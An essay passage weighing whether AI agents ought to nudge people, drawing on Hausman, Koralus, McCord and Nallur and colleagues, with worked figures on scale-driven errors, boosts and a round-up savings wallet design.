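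Hausman still defends nudges, but he bases his defence on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. For example, fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other important advantage. He considers such generalisations too unreliable to justify coercion but good enough to justify a weak nudge that anyone can refuse.

This argument is a convincing defence of nudging people at a cafeteria counter, but it is less useful for defending an AI agent. It depends partly on nudges being weak, and an agent that learns what works on each person does so to make its nudges stronger. The argument also covers only benefits that almost nobody disputes, which excludes decisions such as whether to leave a secure job, where no rule of thumb can settle what is best.

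One reply is that an agent, unlike Carolyn, can ask each person what they want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes agents that distinguish fleeting wants from values people would endorse on reflection, and *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from what they do. These methods would help someone who, in Lichtenberg's example, wants both to eat cake and to be fit in old age. Both desires are real, and an agent could ask the person which should take priority on weekdays.

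Asking people what they want helps less when they have no settled view. Nancy may say yes both when the agent asks whether she wants security in old age and when it asks whether she wants to enjoy her money while she is young. Inferring her goals from her behaviour is no easier, because her behaviour includes the lapses the nudge is supposed to correct, so someone has to decide which actions reflect her goals and which are mistakes.

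In *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute reply to Sunstein, Brendan McCord argues that the Choice Engine itself would make that decision, and would then judge Nancy by a standard it had set. Its advice would partly shape her later preferences, until she wanted whatever it recommended. McCord has no direct evidence that this would happen, but Hausman's argument makes it plausible. If nudges help to form preferences, users' contentment is weak evidence that the nudges were good for them.

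*Behavior Latticing* suggests letting users edit what the system proposes, which would at least let them correct its guesses. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a good life when the AI's assessment conflicts with the user's, a question that editing can't answer.

### Can people really opt out?

An opt-out doesn't help people who don't know they need it. Koralus notes that some employees stay in a pension plan because they never look at the paperwork, and that they regain their full choice only by spending time on it.

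Suppose an employer enrols 1,000 people in a plan that suits 800 of them. Of the other 200, 120 leave and 80 never notice. The opt-out protects the 120 who leave, but how the other 80 fare depends on how much harm the plan does and whether they can undo it later. The inertia that makes a default effective also stops people from opting out, so an easy opt-out can't justify a default that would seriously hurt people who don't notice it.

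An agent adds another difficulty because people may forget what they agreed to. Nallur and colleagues warn that people may not know whether they can withdraw their consent. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that people can keep the final choice and still lack control over the action that follows.

McCord's more ambitious objection is that people who rely on good advice for years lose the ability to judge when to reject it. He appeals to John Stuart Mill, who thought mental and moral powers grow through use, like muscles. He also cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. The study shows that help can replace the practice people need to learn. But learning is rarely the goal when someone buys a car, so the objection matters less there. It is more serious for decisions about careers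 or medical treatment, where people have to live with the result and often have to choose again.

### What changes with scale

DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges in government trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points. At that rate, a nudge that reaches 100 million people would get 1.4 million more of them to do what it encourages.

Scale also changes the risk of error. Suppose 1,000 choice architects each serve 100,000 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of steering its users towards the wrong option. About 100 of them will err, so about 10 million people will get bad guidance. If a single architect with the same 10% chance of error serves everybody, the expected number is also 10 million, but the possible outcomes are very different. With *n* independent architects of equal size, the standard deviation of the misdirected share is:

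√(0.10 × 0.90 / *n*)

| | 1,000 independent architects | One architect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number misdirected | 10 million | 10 million |
| Standard deviation | About 0.95 million | 30 million |
| What is likely to happen | Between 8 and 12 million misdirected | 90% chance of none, 10% chance of all 100 million |

Most people who get bad guidance won't follow it. But if a nudge shifts choices by 1.4 percentage points, misdirecting 10 million people leads to 140,000 bad decisions, and misdirecting 100 million leads to 1.4 million.

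A bad decision often does more damage when many people make the same one. A family can help one relative who picked a bad pension fund, but not if everyone in the family picked it. One system steering everyone can therefore do more harm on average than 1,000 separate choice architects who are each as likely to be wrong. The average harm would be the same if the damage from each bad decision didn't depend on what other people chose. Errors are also easier to spot when some people escape them. If 100 of the 1,000 architects recommend a poor fund, their customers can see others doing better.

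A single architect also has advantages. It can do more research, and if that cuts its chance of error to 5%, the expected harm halves. It can withhold a nudge from a random group of users to get a comparison it would otherwise lack. It can also fix a mistake for everybody at once.

The 1,000 architects may not be independent either. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data can share weaknesses, which outsiders can then exploit. Agencies already do something similar when they sell advice on getting a business mentioned by ChatGPT. A thousand shops that use one model could also easily make the same mistake at the same time.

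Personalisation reduces only some of this risk. A wrong guess that Susan likes to take financial risks affects only her, but if the designers told the system to maximise savings and forgot about debt, that mistake affects every user in debt, however carefully the system tailors each message.

### Koralus's argument against central nudging

Koralus thinks people may need AI to cope with increasingly complicated decisions, but if they use it, they may end up living by priorities that somebody else chose. He calls this "autocomplete for life", a phrase he takes from McCord.

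He worries mainly about how societies learn. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works, and the world changes. When people make their own decisions, they notice changes in different places and adjust, as buyers and sellers do when a good becomes scarce. Scientists likewise correct one another without a central office to decide what is true. If everyone sees their options through one system, they rarely examine the options it ranks low, so they have fewer chances to discover that its model is out of date.

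Koralus applies this to pensions. When employers promised a pension based on final salary, workers could sensibly accept what they were given. After many employers stopped offering these pensions, the same habit left people unprepared. Automatic enrolment helps them save, but it may also preserve the habit of not thinking about retirement, which could hurt them if conditions change again. Koralus presents this as a possibility and has not measured how much learning people lose.

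He also argues that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for personalised nudges, because people who see different things have no shared experience to complain about. A general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be of little use, much like a cookie banner.

Koralus doubts that anyone would willingly buy an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings, and concludes that many AI nudges make sense only under central control. But people buy apps that block social media, and they put alarm clocks across the bedroom. His argument is stronger against agents that employers, platforms or governments provide. Even there, his phrase "soft totalitarianism" seems too strong for the small average effects researchers have measured, although a system that mediated nearly every decision could have a larger effect than any single nudge.

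### Agents that ask questions

Koralus wants agents to behave like a good philosophy tutor instead of steering people. Such a tutor makes sure that students consider the main questions but doesn't try to win them over to a particular answer. He calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering an appropriate range of further questions.

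One of his examples is a hurried customer who chooses fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would make the same choice after an hour's thought. Then the delivery app displays the most popular dish in the area, and he worries about missing out and orders that instead. The app has replaced a choice he would have kept on reflection with one he wouldn't. A tutor-like agent might ask whether he would still want the dish if nobody else had ordered it.

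Many people use agents because they don't want more questions. Lichtenberg quotes the philosopher Sarah Conly, who hates reviewing her insurance, pension and mortgage options. Koralus replies that people need only respond to questions that come up, and that the agent should keep the effort low. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether there are lovelier friends at another table. This is reasonable, but for most small purchases his agent would then act much like a well-chosen default.

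Questions can also steer. Koralus admits this, and the app in his example phrases its display as a question. In Li's test with simulated shoppers, truthful answers to a slanted question led to the sponsored product. Koralus therefore requires the agent itself to seek the truth, but a user can't easily check whether it does. His practical proposals offer more protection. Users would own and control their agents, keep their deliberations private, and choose among competing sets of questions that different communities develop. Without that competition, a single tutor asking 100 million people the same questions would also be a central choice architect.

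A modest version of steering people for their own good has some support. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which prompting people to examine an AI's advice reduced their over-reliance on it.

### Boosts

Another alternative is to teach people to choose better. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) calls this a boost. A boost improves a skill that people can use for their own goals, its purpose has to be visible to them, and they can decline to take part.

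A boost can be as simple as teaching someone a different way to handle numbers. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, though many people would guess it is almost certain. The answer is easier to see with 1,000 imagined people. Ten have the disease and nine of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so only nine of the 98 positive results are correct. Someone who learns this method can use it on the next test without the agent.

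*Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) describes small-business owners who learned simple accounting rules, such as keeping business and personal money separate. Teaching these rules worked better than conventional accounting training. The paper also includes self-nudging, in which people learn to change their own surroundings, for instance by storing tempting food out of reach or adjusting their phone notifications. The person is then her own choice architect, so nobody else decides what is good for her.

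Boosts largely avoid the problems of hidden preferences and central control, but they require time and motivation. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts can shift responsibility onto individuals and may increase inequality if some people find them easier to use than others do. Nudges towards better options, by contrast, have tended to help people with less education and lower incomes most. Companies may also have little reason to offer boosts, because a customer who learns to compare funds is harder to steer.

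### A savings agent that both sides could accept

Nallur and colleagues propose a list of questions for designers to answer at each stage of building a nudging system. Their example is an electronic wallet that rounds up payments, puts the difference into savings and recommends financial products. A user who makes 60 payments a month, with an average round-up of 50 cents, saves $360 a year without much effort.

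Saving $30 a month isn't good for everyone. If someone owes money on a credit card at 22% interest and earns 4% on savings, saving that money instead of paying down the card costs them about $32 in the first year. A single $35 overdraft fee would cost more than they save in a month.

The table lists some of the questions, adapted to a wallet with ten million users, with suggested answers that both defenders and critics of nudging could accept.

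| Stage | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Whose interests are involved? | The user's, her dependants' and the company's. The company earns the same whether or not she saves |
| Requirements | Which decisions does the wallet nudge, and through which bias? | Small transfers, through inertia |
| Design | How does the user give and withdraw consent? | She answers yes or no at sign-up, can stop with one tap, and has to renew each year |
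| Design | How does the wallet avoid harm? | It pauses when her balance is low or she has card debt |
| Deployment | How do the designers learn about mistakes? | They try it on 100,000 randomly chosen users who said yes and compare overdrafts and debts with those of similar users who are still waiting |
| Deployment | Which value gives way in a conflict? | The savings target gives way to her wish to spend |

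If the wallet asks users at sign-up whether they want automatic saving, they choose the goal themselves, as critics want, which makes the wallet closer to self-nudging than to paternalism. Users who say yes still benefit from inertia, which is what defenders value. Defenders may dislike the question, because some people who would have benefited from automatic saving will say no. There would be few such people if savers respond as people did in the organ-donor experiment, but that was a hypothetical choice about something very different.

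The yearly renewal is a harder compromise because it protects people who have forgotten about the transfers but also cuts off forgetful savers who were happy with them. Letting users withdraw the money at any time without a penalty would make a longer period between renewals easier to accept. Nallur and colleagues say that people should be able to sidestep a nudge without any effort. No default fully meets that standard, but one that users can turn off with a single tap comes close.

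The company's incentives need continuing attention. Jenkins and colleagues warn that designs that allow helpful nudging may also allow automated persuasion at scale. A wallet that detects when ten million people are willing to save could also detect when they are willing to borrow. Both sides therefore have reason to keep its data away from the company's lending business and to have outsiders check that separation.

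Agreement becomes harder when the wallet recommends investments. Nallur and colleagues ask who decides how much risk is acceptable for someone who doesn't fully understand it. There is no widely accepted rule of thumb for this, so the agent has more reason to ask questions than to set a default. It could ask when she will need the money and what she would do if she lost a third of it that year. It could also teach her to check fees, a skill she can use with any provider. If a fund earns 5% a year before costs, a fee of one percentage point a year leaves her with about a quarter less after 30 years.
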